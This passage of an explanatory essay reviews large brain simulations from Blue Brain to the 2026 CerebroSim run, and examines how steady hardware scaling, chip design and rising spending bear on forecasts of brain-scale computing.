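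Electricity is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2008, when Markram estimated that powering a simulation of the human brain on existing chips would cost about $3 billion a year. Ten LineShines would draw about 420 megawatts, which costs about $370 million a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Memory has improved less. Markram also estimated that the simulation would have to process about 500 petabytes of data. Holding all of it in memory at once would require memory chips that alone cost $1 billion at $2 per gigabyte.

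### What the project delivered

Blue Brain published its first major result in the journal Cell in October 2015. Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment* describes it as a reconstruction of a piece of rat cortex the size of a grain of sand, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Markram's team reported that the model reproduced a range of laboratory experiments without special tuning for each one. Changing the simulated calcium level also switched the neurons between firing together and firing more independently. Zusi reports in *Digital Rat Brain* that Markram called the work a "proof of concept".

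The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Michael Buice doubted that the model's detail explained its behaviour. In a commentary that year, they noted that some of the settings that controlled the network's excitability came from simple empirical rules for how synapses release their chemicals. Much of the detail in the neurons was probably irrelevant to some of the main predictions. If so, a model that needed far less computing could have made those predictions, which weakens the case for using a laptop's worth of computing to simulate each neuron.

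The 2015 model was also much smaller than planned. Markram's 2012 chart shows a 100-column model in 2011 and a 10,000-column model, a complete rodent brain, in 2014. At 10,000 neurons per column, the published model equaled about three columns. The largest supercomputers had become more than ten times as fast since 2008, but the number of neurons had only tripled. The team had used much of that time to improve the model's accuracy by regularly rebuilding the column with more data and more rules.

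The project reached the scale of a mouse brain by the time it closed at the end of 2024. The Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* gives totals of 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses, along with an atlas of the cells in 737 regions of the mouse brain. The 70 million neurons are over 2,000 times as many as in the 2015 model, but less than a thousandth of the number in a human brain.

EPFL declared the Blue Brain Project's mission accomplished. The project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines this as having overcome most of the major obstacles to building model mouse brains, and parts of rat and human brains, with semi-automated software. The models are averages, "not exact digital twins of a specific brain", and are simpler in regions that researchers know less about. This is a real achievement, but not the human brain that Markram had promised at TED. On the tenth anniversary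 of that talk, Orbiter (2019) reprinted The Atlantic's verdict that he "did not succeed".

An independent non-profit foundation took over from the project in 2025. The Blue Brain Project says the foundation provides virtual laboratories where researchers can build and simulate digital copies of brain tissue. The foundation inherited over 18 million lines of code, among other material. EPFL's *Blue Brain at Neuroscience 2024* (2024) also lists more than 100,000 electrical recordings and over 5,000 reconstructed neuron shapes. That is roughly one shape for every 14,000 neurons in the project's total, so software had to generate the others.

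### The Human Brain Project

Markram had meanwhile taken the goal of simulating a human brain to a much larger programme, the Human Brain Project. It began as a proposal from about 130 universities for up to €1 billion from the European Union over ten years. Markram compared the planned simulation to a large telescope, because researchers would book time on it to test theories, study diseases and try out drugs. The European Union chose the proposal in 2013.

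The project soon lost the trust of many neuroscientists. Its organizers had given more weight to computing technology to win the funding, and critics thought it was abandoning the brain research that had made it interesting. A mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt, helped revise its scientific plan and management. The project then moved further away from building one complete brain and towards providing databases, brain atlases and software for other researchers.

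The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without a cellular simulation of a human brain. BioTechniques' *The Human Brain Project* reports that it involved 155 institutions in 19 countries, received €607 million in grants and produced over 3,000 academic papers. The project also left a permanent research platform, EBRAINS. Helmholtz's *Human Brain Project celebrates successful completion* (2023) lists among the project's achievements computer models of individual patients' brains for treating epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. These results show that brain models can be useful long before anyone simulates all the neurons, but they don't show that the original goal was close.

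### The argument about detail

Terry Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, had predicted at the start that Blue Brain was "bound to fail" because the mind was too mysterious to model. Other critics objected that nobody can measure the connections made by all 100 trillion synapses in a human brain. Markram agreed, but replied in 2012 that he didn't need to. A developing fetus builds a brain by following rules about which types of cell to make, where to put them and how to connect them. If researchers could discover those rules, software could apply them too, and experiments would show where the rules needed correcting.

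This is a good reply if the goal is a typical brain. But people whose brains developed under the same rules have different memories, so the rules alone can't reproduce a particular person's brain. A brain built this way would presumably resemble a newborn's, and Markram suggested checking a model of a newborn's brain against what babies can and cannot do. The simulated brain would then have to learn adult abilities, and a simulation that ran 100 times slower than real time would take a century to simulate the first year of learning.

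Critics also thought the project lacked a theory of what the brain's activity accomplishes, and without one it is hard to tell whether a simulation works. Markram liked to compare Blue Brain with the Human Genome Project, but the genome project had the clear goal of producing a complete sequence. Synchronized firing and waves of activity in a simulated cortex are weak evidence of success because much simpler models produce them too.

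Sceptics suspected that a model with so many adjustable numbers could produce whatever its builders wanted. Felix Schürmann, Blue Brain's project manager, replied that experiments on real neurons tightly constrained the numbers. That is a reasonable defence of the individual neurons, but it doesn't show that the circuit does anything useful for an animal. Markram planned a better test, which was to put a complete simulated rat brain into a robot and see whether it bumped into walls. Because this required a whole brain, it couldn't guide the work on the column.

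Markram also argued that building a model was the best way to discover what neuroscientists did not know. If a complete simulation failed to become conscious, he told Lehrer, the question would be "What are we missing?" That is a fair reason to build models, but it undermines the ten-year date, because researchers who expect to discover gaps can't predict how long it will take to fill them.

### Where computing or data fell short

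Even if Markram's team had known everything it needed to know about the human brain, it would have lacked the computing power to keep the 2009 promise. When the ten years ended, the fastest supercomputer was still more than 100 times too slow by Markram's own estimate.

Limited computing power is a weaker explanation for the missing rodent brain simulation. He estimated in 2012 that simulating a rat brain needed 10^15 FLOP/s, which the fastest machine had reached in 2008. His more demanding 2006 estimate was about 4.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which was available by 2018. Blue Brain did not own the world's fastest computer, so limited access may have caused some of the delay. But its mouse brain still had simplified regions in 2024, which EPFL attributed to a lack of knowledge about them.

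The 2012 timetable for the human brain is the clearest case. Markram asked for an exascale computer and gave 2023 as the date. The first one appeared in 2022, but no human brain model followed. Memory and software could also have limited such a machine, but the team had no complete human model to run on it. Most of its detailed measurements came from rodents, and ethical limits on human experiments kept it from collecting the same data from people. With a faster computer, the team could have simulated more neurons but would still have lacked data on how those neurons should behave.

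## Brain-sized networks on supercomputers since 2009

Blue Brain simulated each neuron in so much detail that it never came close to the number of neurons in a human brain. Other groups put scale first and simulated networks with as many neurons and synapses as a cat or human brain. Almost all of them used point neurons to reduce the computation needed. These simulations also differ in their real-time factor, the number of seconds of computing needed to simulate one second of brain activity. A simulation with a factor of 1 runs at the same speed as a living brain.

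### The cat-scale run

In November 2009, Dharmendra Modha of IBM told a supercomputing conference that his team had simulated a cat's brain. The network had 1.617 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, rather more than a cat's cortex contains. It ran on a Blue Gene supercomputer with 144 terabytes of memory. IBM's program needed about 16 bytes per synapse, or 142 terabytes. This nearly filled the memory, so faster processors would not have let the team simulate a larger network.

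Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compare the speeds of such simulations in *Digital Twin Brain*. They report that IBM's ran 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second in its neurons' average firing rate. At the listed average of 19.1 spikes a second, it ran about 12,300 times slower than real time, so one second of activity took almost three and a half hours to simulate.

Markram, who four months earlier had promised a human brain within ten years, wrote an open letter to IBM's chief technical officer accusing Modha of "mass deception" and calling the paper a "hoax". Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* explains that the two men disagreed about what it means to model a cat's brain. Modha's simulated neurons had a cell body and simplified spikes but no branches, unlike the detailed neurons of Blue Brain.

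Markram was right that the name was overstated. The network had no senses or muscles, and it lacked the cerebellum, which organizes movement. Its activity looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like cat behaviour. But Scientific American made the same criticism of Markram's more detailed model, so the extra detail had not yet produced more lifelike behaviour. The word "hoax" is hard to justify, because he objected to how simple the neurons were and did not dispute that IBM had run them.

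Modha also predicted that the largest supercomputer would simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time by 2019. The first network with as many neurons as a human brain came several years later and ran at least 65 times slower than real time.

### The K computer

In 2013, researchers used NEST, a program for simulating point neurons, to simulate 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. The run used 82,944 nodes, the separate computers that make up a supercomputer. Simulating one second of activity took 2,482 seconds, or about 41 minutes. Lu and colleagues list no firing rate for this run. The nodes had nine times as much memory as IBM's machine, but the network had only a quarter more synapses, so more memory does not necessarily allow a proportionally larger network.

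Better software made a large difference on the same computer. By 2019, a program called MONET had simulated 6.04 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses, taking 322 seconds for each second of simulated activity. It handled twice as many synapses as the NEST run, nearly eight times as fast and on fewer nodes. The comparison is not quite fair, because the neurons in the NEST run had no positions in space. MONET's neurons lay in layered sheets and connected according to distance, so its designers could divide the sheets into tiles and give each processor a tile, which kept the distance most spikes had to travel short.

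MONET also simulated a human-sized cerebellum of 68 billion neurons, at a real-time factor of 416. The cerebellum contains most of the human brain's neurons, but Lu and colleagues give it only about 85 synapses per neuron. At that density, the model had fewer than six trillion synapses, less than IBM's cat-scale network. IBM reached 65 billion neurons with Compass, a program written to model its neuromorphic chip, but with 16 trillion synapses and a real-time factor of 388. Synapses take up most of the memory, so the number of neurons is a poor measure of how demanding a simulation is.

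### The Digital Brain

In a 2023 preprint, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai described a human-scale simulation of the whole brain, with cortex, cerebellum and thalamus together, although *CORTEX* (2024) states that nobody had yet done this. The published version, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024), reports running 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. The system, called the Digital Brain, uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are point neurons whose voltage drains away between inputs. The real-time factor was 65 at an average of 7 spikes a second, 78.8 at 15 and 118.8 at 30.

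The team saved work by updating the neurons once a millisecond, a tenth as often as in the NEST run. Within one simulated second, the neurons' voltages were off by about 5% compared with those computed using a much finer time-step.

To build the model, the researchers scanned the brain of the paper's corresponding author and divided the images into small cubes called voxels. The amount of grey matter in each voxel determined how many neurons it received. A second type of scan, which follows the bundles of fibres between regions, gave the probability that neurons in one voxel connect to neurons in another. The computer then generated the synapses at random according to those probabilities.

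Neurons in the model's cortex received an average of 1,000 inputs and those in its cerebellum 100, which adds up to about 24 trillion synapses, half the published total. The model gives both excitatory and inhibitory signals a fast and a slow component, so the published total may count each connection twice.

Lu and colleagues then adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the simulated blood-oxygen signals resembled the scans. For a resting brain, the average correlation was 0.93. The fit is good, but the same scans had been used to set the strengths, so it is not an independent test. The researchers also made these adjustments on a network of only 200 million neurons, and found that larger networks gave highly consistent signals. A voxel in the cortex covers more than 800,000 neurons on average, so a scan measures only their combined activity. It cannot show that a model needs 86 billion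 neurons or that the individual neurons behave correctly.

In the commentary *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) estimate that the Digital Brain had roughly a tenth of a human brain's synapses and used roughly a tenth of the speed of an exascale machine. They conclude that today's largest supercomputers are about powerful enough to model every synapse in a human brain. But their estimate uses theoretical peak speed. Each graphics processor could perform about 9 trillion operations a second, and even the fastest stage of the calculation reached only about 0.15 trillion. Lu and colleagues attribute this to data movement and memory size. A machine with ten times the peak speed would help much less if it could not also move ten times as much data.

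### A mouse cortex with detailed neurons

The largest recent simulation of detailed neurons is far smaller: a mouse cortex with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, presented in November 2025 by the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions. Dueweke (2025) reports that it covers 86 connected brain regions and uses the Allen Institute's measurements of cell types and connections. Each neuron has hundreds of compartments. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that the model ran at most 32 times slower than real time on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. He said detailed simulations are often thousands of times slower, even when they are much smaller.

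This run provides a check on the estimates of what a detailed human brain would need. It performed an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 operations a second, which over 32 seconds comes to

7.31 × 10^15 × 32 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^10 operations per neuron

for each second of activity. That is over ten times the laptop's worth of computing that Markram allowed for a neuron. For 86 billion neurons, it comes to about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, within a factor of five of the 10^22 that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 for the electrical state of every piece of every neuron. Human neurons may need more computing than mouse neurons, which would bring the two figures closer.

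But a real machine would have to be much faster than that, because the mouse simulation ran at only about 2% of the speed that Fugaku's nodes reach on the TOP500 test. At the same efficiency, simulating a human brain in real time would take a machine rated at about 10^23 FLOP/s, over 50,000 times as fast as LineShine.

Arkhipov thinks a monkey brain of 6 billion neurons could fit on Fugaku. But he warned that being able to run a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". The simulated mouse cortex cannot learn, has no detailed sensory input and leaves out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. He said adding them properly would require much more data than anyone has.

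### What the Jülich group ran and what it estimated

Researchers at Germany's Jülich Research Centre have not run a brain-sized simulation, although press reports have credited them with one. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann writes that they had shown that a network with the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could be "scaled up and run" on JUPITER, an exascale machine. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) give those numbers as an extrapolation in the technical paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*.

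The largest network the group actually ran had 230.4 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses. It used 1,024 graphics processors on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer whose rules prevented larger runs. For bigger networks, the researchers used what they call dry runs, in which four processors each built their own share of a huge network as if thousands of others were building the rest. A dry run measures the memory and build time each share needs, but no spikes travel, so it gives no real-time factor. In the two fastest configurations, real runs also needed more memory than the dry runs had predicted.

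The estimate is still useful. This software stores every synapse separately, which makes individual connections easier to change, and its largest run had about 25 bytes of graphics memory available per synapse. The same group's model of a macaque's visual cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, ran 15 times slower than real time on 32 graphics processors.

### CerebroSim

The largest simulation by number of synapses dates from September 2026. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, the fastest machine on the TOP500. They used 18,432 of its nodes, with 11.2 million processor cores. As in the Digital Brain, scans determined how many neurons each voxel had and how likely the voxels were to connect. The strengths of the synapses never change, because the researchers thought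 too little was known to set the parameters for learning across a whole brain.

The main computation took about 2,900 seconds, but Feng and colleagues do not report how much brain activity it simulated. Without that number, readers cannot calculate the real-time factor, so they cannot tell from the paper whether CerebroSim is faster or slower than the Digital Brain.

It relies on three techniques, one for messages between processors, one for updating neurons and one for saving memory.

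When a neuron fires, its spike has to reach processors all over the machine. The average message in CerebroSim is only 357 bytes, while the machine's network works best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sent separately, such small messages would use only about 4% of a connection's capacity. CerebroSim therefore passes them through a series of intermediate processors, which bundle messages going in the same direction. Because spikes take time to travel along axons, a spike has on average about 76 time-steps before it must take effect. The program sends the urgent spikes first and moves the others while the processors are computing. With this approach, the whole program ran 59% to 262% faster than with standard communication software.

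Two processor cores working in parallel may try to add a spike to the same neuron at the same moment, and one of the additions can get lost. Programmers usually prevent this by locking the neuron while one core updates it, which makes the other core wait. CerebroSim avoids locks by assigning each neuron to a single thread (a stream of instructions running on a core). Each thread checks all the incoming spikes and handles only those for its own neurons.

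A neuron's spikes go to only a small fraction of the processors, so CerebroSim's index leaves out neurons that have no targets on a given processor. In a test on 144 nodes, this reduced memory use to 65% of the original. The program can also regenerate synapses instead of storing them. It keeps a seed, a number that makes a random-number generator produce the same sequence every time, and uses it to recompute the synapses' targets, strengths and delays whenever a neuron fires. This method reduced memory use to 21.8%.

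Even with these techniques, CerebroSim sustained only 24.44 petaflop/s, or 1.1% of the nodes' combined theoretical peak of about 2,220 petaflop/s. The percentage is low because delivering a spike takes very little arithmetic but many memory fetches. The program looks up a list of synapses, finds neurons scattered across memory and adds a number to each. Each LineShine node can perform about 120 operations in the time it takes to fetch one eight-byte number from its fastest memory, so a program that performed one addition for every number it fetched would reach less than 1% of the peak.

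Tiny messages would have caused an even worse delay if CerebroSim had not combined them and sent most of them during the computation. This works only when there is enough computation to overlap with the sending. When the researchers spread half a brain over all 18,432 nodes, efficiency fell to 71%, compared with 93% on half as many nodes. A related paper from the same university, Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, describes another source of delay. Before a neuron can move on to the next period, the simulation has to confirm that every spike from the last one has arrived, so fast processors wait for slow ones.

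Forecasts that compare a brain's requirement with a machine's peak speed do not account for this loss. If a simulation runs at 1% of peak speed, the machine has to be 100 times as fast as the operation count suggests. That is 6.6 doublings, or about eleven years at one doubling every 1.7 years.

### What made this scale possible

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Real-time factor |
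|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM cat-scale, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | point | Blue Gene/P | about 12,300 |
| NEST, 2013 | 1.9 billion | 11.1 trillion | point | K computer | 2,482 |
| MONET, 2019 | 6.0 billion | 24.5 trillion | point | K computer | 322 |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | detailed | Fugaku | 32 |
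| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point | LineShine | not reported |

Larger conventional machines explain most of the growth in network size. CerebroSim has eleven times as many synapses as IBM's network, and the nodes it used have over 70 times as much memory in total as IBM's machine. That is about 100 bytes per synapse, enough to store the whole network, but Feng and colleagues do not say whether the full run stored the synapses or regenerated them.

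The two runs on the K computer suggest that algorithms mattered more for speed. Feng and colleagues also gained speed through their algorithm, which let processors run ahead and correct themselves when a late spike arrived. On a model of a marmoset's brain, their program was over 22 times as fast as NEST. Some of the Digital Brain's speed came from its longer time-steps, which reduce accuracy.

Simple neuron models did not become simpler between 2009 and 2026, so they can't explain the growth in network size, but no group could have reached 86 billion neurons without them. The computing capacity used per neuron is the machine's speed multiplied by the real-time factor and divided by the number of neurons. By this measure, a detailed neuron in the mouse cortex model used about 15,000 times as much capacity as a point neuron in the Digital Brain, partly because the mouse model has more synapses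 per neuron. Faster hardware would need almost 14 doublings to make up the difference, which would take about 24 years at one doubling every 1.7 years.

All of these simulations ran on ordinary processors or graphics processors, so for point neurons, steady scaling was enough to reach the size of a human brain, though not its speed. Wang and Aimone expect the next improvements to be harder. Learning and dendrites could make the neurons, rather than the synapses, the main computational load, and neuromorphic hardware might then suit the work better than graphics processors. They also point out that many brain disorders develop over weeks or months, so researchers need simulations that run much faster than real time. At the Digital Brain's best speed, simulating one month would take more than five years.

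### Wiring from a random-number generator

CerebroSim regenerates each synapse when it is needed instead of storing it in memory. For a network that never changes, this simulates a brain's wiring as well as a stored network does. The connections in a stored network of this type also come from a random-number generator, which runs once at the start. Both methods can give every neuron the same targets each time it fires, which produces the same spikes.

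The main weakness of both versions is that they contain little measured data. CerebroSim divides the brain into about 20,000 voxels, so the scans provide at most 400 million numbers for the connections between them. The network has 100 trillion synapses, or about 250,000 for each of those numbers. The scans limit how many fibres run between two regions, but individual neurons are connected at random.

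That may not matter for some purposes. If a seizure depends on the overall balance between excitation and inhibition, many different random networks with the same balance could reproduce it. In Feng and colleagues' model, neurons fired more irregularly and in more clusters in the epileptic condition than in the normal one. The evidence is modest, because the plots show only 5,638 neurons and the researchers acknowledge that the output of such simulations does not yet match brain scans well.

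Random wiring would be no better than Markram's rules of development for copying a particular person. Regenerating connections from a seed would also stop saving memory, because a seed can reproduce only the connections it originally generated, and the program would have to store every change made by learning. The method, like Izhikevich's before it, therefore suits only brains that have learned nothing.

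Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex helped develop this way of regenerating synapses on graphics processors. Tangermann quotes him as saying that researchers may be able to make simulations "of the size of a brain", but not "simulations of the brain". Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, thinks size is valuable in itself, because large networks can do things that small ones can't. They can both be right, since a network of the correct size is useful for studying the effects of size even if its wiring doesn't match any real person's brain.

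Memory no longer prevents a simulation with real wiring. The LineShine nodes that ran CerebroSim had about 17 times the memory needed for a 600-terabyte list of 100 trillion connections, but nobody has mapped that many real connections. The fruit-fly brain that researchers finished mapping in 2024 has 54.5 million synapses, and CerebroSim has nearly two million times as many.

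## What counts as a hardware breakthrough

The largest brain simulations have all run on ordinary processors or graphics processors. Between 2000 and 2026, the components of these chips shrank, and designers also changed how the chips represent numbers, how much work each instruction does and where the memory sits. Advocates of steady scaling and advocates of hardware breakthroughs can both cite these design changes as evidence, depending on how they define a breakthrough.

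### The argument for breakthroughs

The case that breakthroughs matter more than steady scaling has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Every technology saturates.
2. Past growth in computing came from a succession of technologies, each replacing one that was running out.
3. The gap that remains between computers and brains is larger than the present technology can close.
4. The date of brain-scale computing therefore depends on when the next technology arrives.

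Almost everyone accepts the first premise. Carroll (2014), in *What is the Pace of Technological Change?*, gives the example of aircraft. The Wright brothers flew at about seven miles an hour in 1903, and about fifty years later the Boeing 707 flew at about 570. Half a century after that, the Boeing 787 was far more complicated but no faster.

Aircraft also show two ways the argument can go wrong. A technology that has saturated on one measure may still improve on another, as airliners did when the 787 burned less fuel. In computing, transistor density now takes about a decade to double, but computing per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. A successor can also exist without replacing the older technology. Supersonic airliners were much faster than the 707, but Carroll notes that they did not make money.

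### Two kinds of breakthrough

Some hardware breakthroughs raise performance above the level the old trend would have reached. Others replace a technology that has reached its limits, so that performance keeps growing at about the same rate.

They have different effects on a forecast. If price-performance doubles every T years, a trend-breaking advance that multiplies it by F brings later dates forward by

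T × log2(F) years.

At a doubling time of 1.7 years, a hundredfold jump equals about eleven years of growth. An advance that only keeps growth on trend doesn't bring any forecast date forward, because the forecaster already assumed that growth would continue. But if that advance comes five years late and nothing improves in the meantime, every later date slips by five years.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined 38 trends in the history of technology for sudden jumps, measuring each jump by the years of progress, at the previous rate, that it delivered at once. Twenty trends had a jump of at least ten years, and 15 had one of at least a century, but only ten events produced a century-sized jump that clearly diverged from the past trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the project as a search for cases of abrupt progress, so the trends were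 not a random sample and the results probably exaggerate how common jumps are.

The results are also hard to apply to computing, which improves so quickly that a jump could be enormous by ordinary standards and still save only a few years. In a field that improves by 1% a year, a century of progress is a 2.7-fold gain, which one good invention might provide. At one doubling every 1.7 years, ten years of progress is a 59-fold gain, and a century is a gain of about 5 × 10^17, which no plausible device could deliver in one step.

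### Kurzweil's succession of technologies

Kurzweil's forecasts depended from the start on breakthroughs to keep computing power growing on trend. His 2001 essay predicted that Moore's Law would end no later than 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide, so critics who cite its end against him are repeating one of his premises. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a brain in about 2023, which meant another technology had to take over before then.

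Ray Kurzweil counted integrated circuits as the fifth "paradigm" of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. The sixth would be circuits built in three dimensions, perhaps from carbon nanotubes. To show that growth had continued through each change, he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 famous calculators and computers. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

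By these figures, the successions sped up the existing trend. According to Kurzweil's fitted formula, $1,000 bought about one calculation per second in 1950 and 2.5 billion in 2000. If speed per dollar had kept doubling every three years, as it had before 1950, it would have risen only about 100,000-fold, so by 2000 it was about 20,000 times higher than it would have been on the earlier trend. This gain came from faster growth over several decades, without any one machine leaping far ahead. The sample may exaggerate the gain a little, because machines ahead of their time are more likely to become famous.

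Four past successions don't guarantee a fifth. Kurzweil illustrates the usual version of this objection with rabbits in Australia, whose numbers grow exponentially until food and space run out. He replies that technology has far larger resources to draw on. Each generation of computers provides better tools for designing the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new options. Many candidate successors were already in laboratories, and he calculated that the physical limits of computing were more than a century away.

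He also offered a mathematical model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the speed that a dollar buys. The model assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that using computers adds to knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed:

V = c1 × W

dW/dt = c2 × V = c1 × c2 × W

Knowledge that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially, and so does speed. Kurzweil then multiplied V in the second equation by spending on computers, N, which also grows exponentially. The growth rate of W then rises over time, so speed grows faster than exponentially. (The simplified formula he printed for this case is wrong, because its exponent grows only with the square of time.)

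The model has no term for a technology running out. It assumes that a given increase in knowledge always adds the same amount of speed, which is what a sceptic doubts, so it can't be used to answer the objection. The list of laboratory candidates is better evidence, but a candidate still has to work and be cheaper than what it replaces. Brooks found that unconventional designs could not keep up while ordinary chips were improving quickly. Investors therefore have the strongest reason to fund a successor only after the old technology slows down, which makes a delay likely.

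Kurzweil was right that computing per dollar would keep growing after transistor scaling slowed, but so far it has grown more slowly than he predicted, and nanotubes did not cause the growth. His formula gives about 10^17 calculations a second for $1,000 at the start of 2026, doubling every ten or eleven months. Buyers were getting about 10^14, a thousandth of that, and the figure was doubling every 20 months.

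### Where the gain per chip came from

Nvidia, which sells most of the chips in question, gives the most detailed account of what did cause it. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by the company's chief scientist, claims that one chip's performance at running neural networks rose 1,000-fold in ten years. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt), an article for Nvidia's blog, reports that IEEE Spectrum named this growth after the company's founder, Jensen Huang. In a 2026 lecture in Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally extended the comparison to the Blackwell generation and put the gain at 5,000-fold in twelve years.

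| Source of the gain | Ten years to the H100 | Twelve years to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats with fewer bits | 16 times | 32 times |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 times | about 13 times |
| Skipping zeros | 2 times | 2 times |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Counting two chips as one | none | 2 times |
| Total | 1,000 times | 5,000 times |

Each column's total is the product of its factors. Dally did not state the factor of 13, which comes from dividing 5,000 by the other factors.

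Shorter numbers save so much because a chip multiplies two numbers by combining every bit of one with every bit of the other. Halving the length of both numbers therefore cuts the work to about a quarter. Going from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8 gives the factor of 16 in the table.

The gain from instructions comes from spreading a fixed amount of energy over more arithmetic. Before a graphics processor can do arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. By Dally's figures, this takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while one multiplication and addition takes 1.5. In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two small matrices (grids of numbers), performing 64 multiplications and 64 additions at once. The arithmetic takes 110 picojoules, but the chip uses the 30 picojoules of overhead only once. The energy for each multiplication and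 addition therefore falls from 31.5 picojoules to about 2.2, a 14-fold reduction.

Skipping zeros in hardware works only if the programmer first sets two of every four weights to zero and retrains the network to recover the lost accuracy.

Better manufacturing contributed surprisingly little to the 5,000-fold gain. Over the twelve years, Nvidia moved from a process called "28 nanometre" to one called "4 nanometre". Dally estimated that this improved performance per watt threefold, rather than the sevenfold implied by the names. He added that the spacing of the metal wires, which he thinks matters most, had also shrunk by slightly less than a factor of three. A 5,000-fold gain is 12.3 doublings, and manufacturing provided 1.6 of them, or about 13%.

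These are a vendor's figures, and they measure the chips differently. The series starts with a 2012 chip performing 3.94 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. For the H100, it gives 4,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, including operations that the chip skips. Growth was far slower at a fixed precision. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites rates for AI chips in general of 28% a year for 32-bit numbers and 38% for 16-bit numbers, which amount to gains of about 12-fold and 25-fold over ten years.

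The table also understates manufacturing's contribution, because smaller transistors made room for Nvidia's matrix circuits. If chips had stayed at 28 nanometres, some of the gain that Dally attributes to design would have been impossible or much more expensive. The table leaves out software improvements too, which over two and a half years made Nvidia's existing A100 chips up to 2.5 times as fast in standard training tests.

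Even with these corrections, design contributed more than manufacturing to the growth in AI performance. This supports the view that transistor scaling can no longer sustain progress in computing, but not the claim that progress has to wait for a new device, because all of these chips use silicon transistors.

### More chips and more money

A machine can be made faster by adding chips as well as by using faster ones. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to early 2025. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so the two contributed equally. Each year, hardware costs rose 1.9-fold and power use doubled, while performance per watt improved by only 34%.

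Performance per dollar improved by about 32% a year (2.5 divided by 1.9), or one doubling every two and a half years. Counted in doublings, 70% of the growth came from spending more. Pilz and colleagues also attribute the growth mainly to a surge in investment, although their cost estimates could be wrong by a factor of three.

The timing formula leaves this out, because it uses a fixed budget. If the budget also doubles, every S years, the wait becomes

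years = log2( gap ) ÷ ( 1/T + 1/S ).

At these rates, T is about 2.5 years and S is about 1.1 years. A thousandfold gap would take 25 years to close on a fixed budget but 7.5 years on a growing one, by which time the buyer would be spending about 125 times as much as at the start.

Neither side of the dispute said much about growing spending. The steady-scaling and breakthrough arguments are both about what hardware can do at a given price. Kurzweil is a partial exception, since his model includes growing expenditure, but he used it to explain why computers get better for the money, and he still fixed the price of his brain-scale machine at $1,000. Extra spending can bring forward the date of a $1,000 brain-scale machine only by funding research, but it directly affects when the largest machine becomes powerful enough.

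Brain researchers have received little of this money. The performance of the leading company-owned machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for government and university machines. In early 2025, the largest known public machine, El Capitan, had 22% of the performance of the largest known private one, Colossus. The human-scale simulation on LineShine and the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku both ran on public machines.

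### Four hard cases

The graphics processor is the strongest example of a breakthrough without a new device. Its simple circuits don't predict which instruction will come next, which helps reduce the overhead of fetching and decoding an instruction to what Dally estimates is about a hundredth of an ordinary processor's. It broke the trend set by ordinary processors but only sustained the overall growth in computing per dollar. A doubling time of 1.7 years is longer than the 12 to 18 months that Moravec reported for the 1980s and 1990s.

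The history of the graphics processor partly supports Kurzweil and partly counts against him. A successor arrived around the time processor clocks stopped getting faster. But companies developed it to sell to video game players, not to rescue Moore's Law, and researchers later found that it was good at training neural networks. In 2012, two graphics processors were enough to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current AI boom. Dally says that even the next generation of chips was designed for graphics and scientific computing. If games had needed less arithmetic, the replacement might have come much later.

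Low-precision arithmetic is harder to classify because it changes what counts as an operation. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts the gain from replacing ordinary 32-bit arithmetic with 16-bit matrix circuits at about tenfold. Most of that gain is real for a neural network. In the 2026 lecture, Dally explained how even four bits can be enough, although they can represent only 16 values. Spreading those values over the whole range of a network's weights would leave wide gaps between them. Cutting off the few extreme weights and placing the 16 values where most of the weights lie makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

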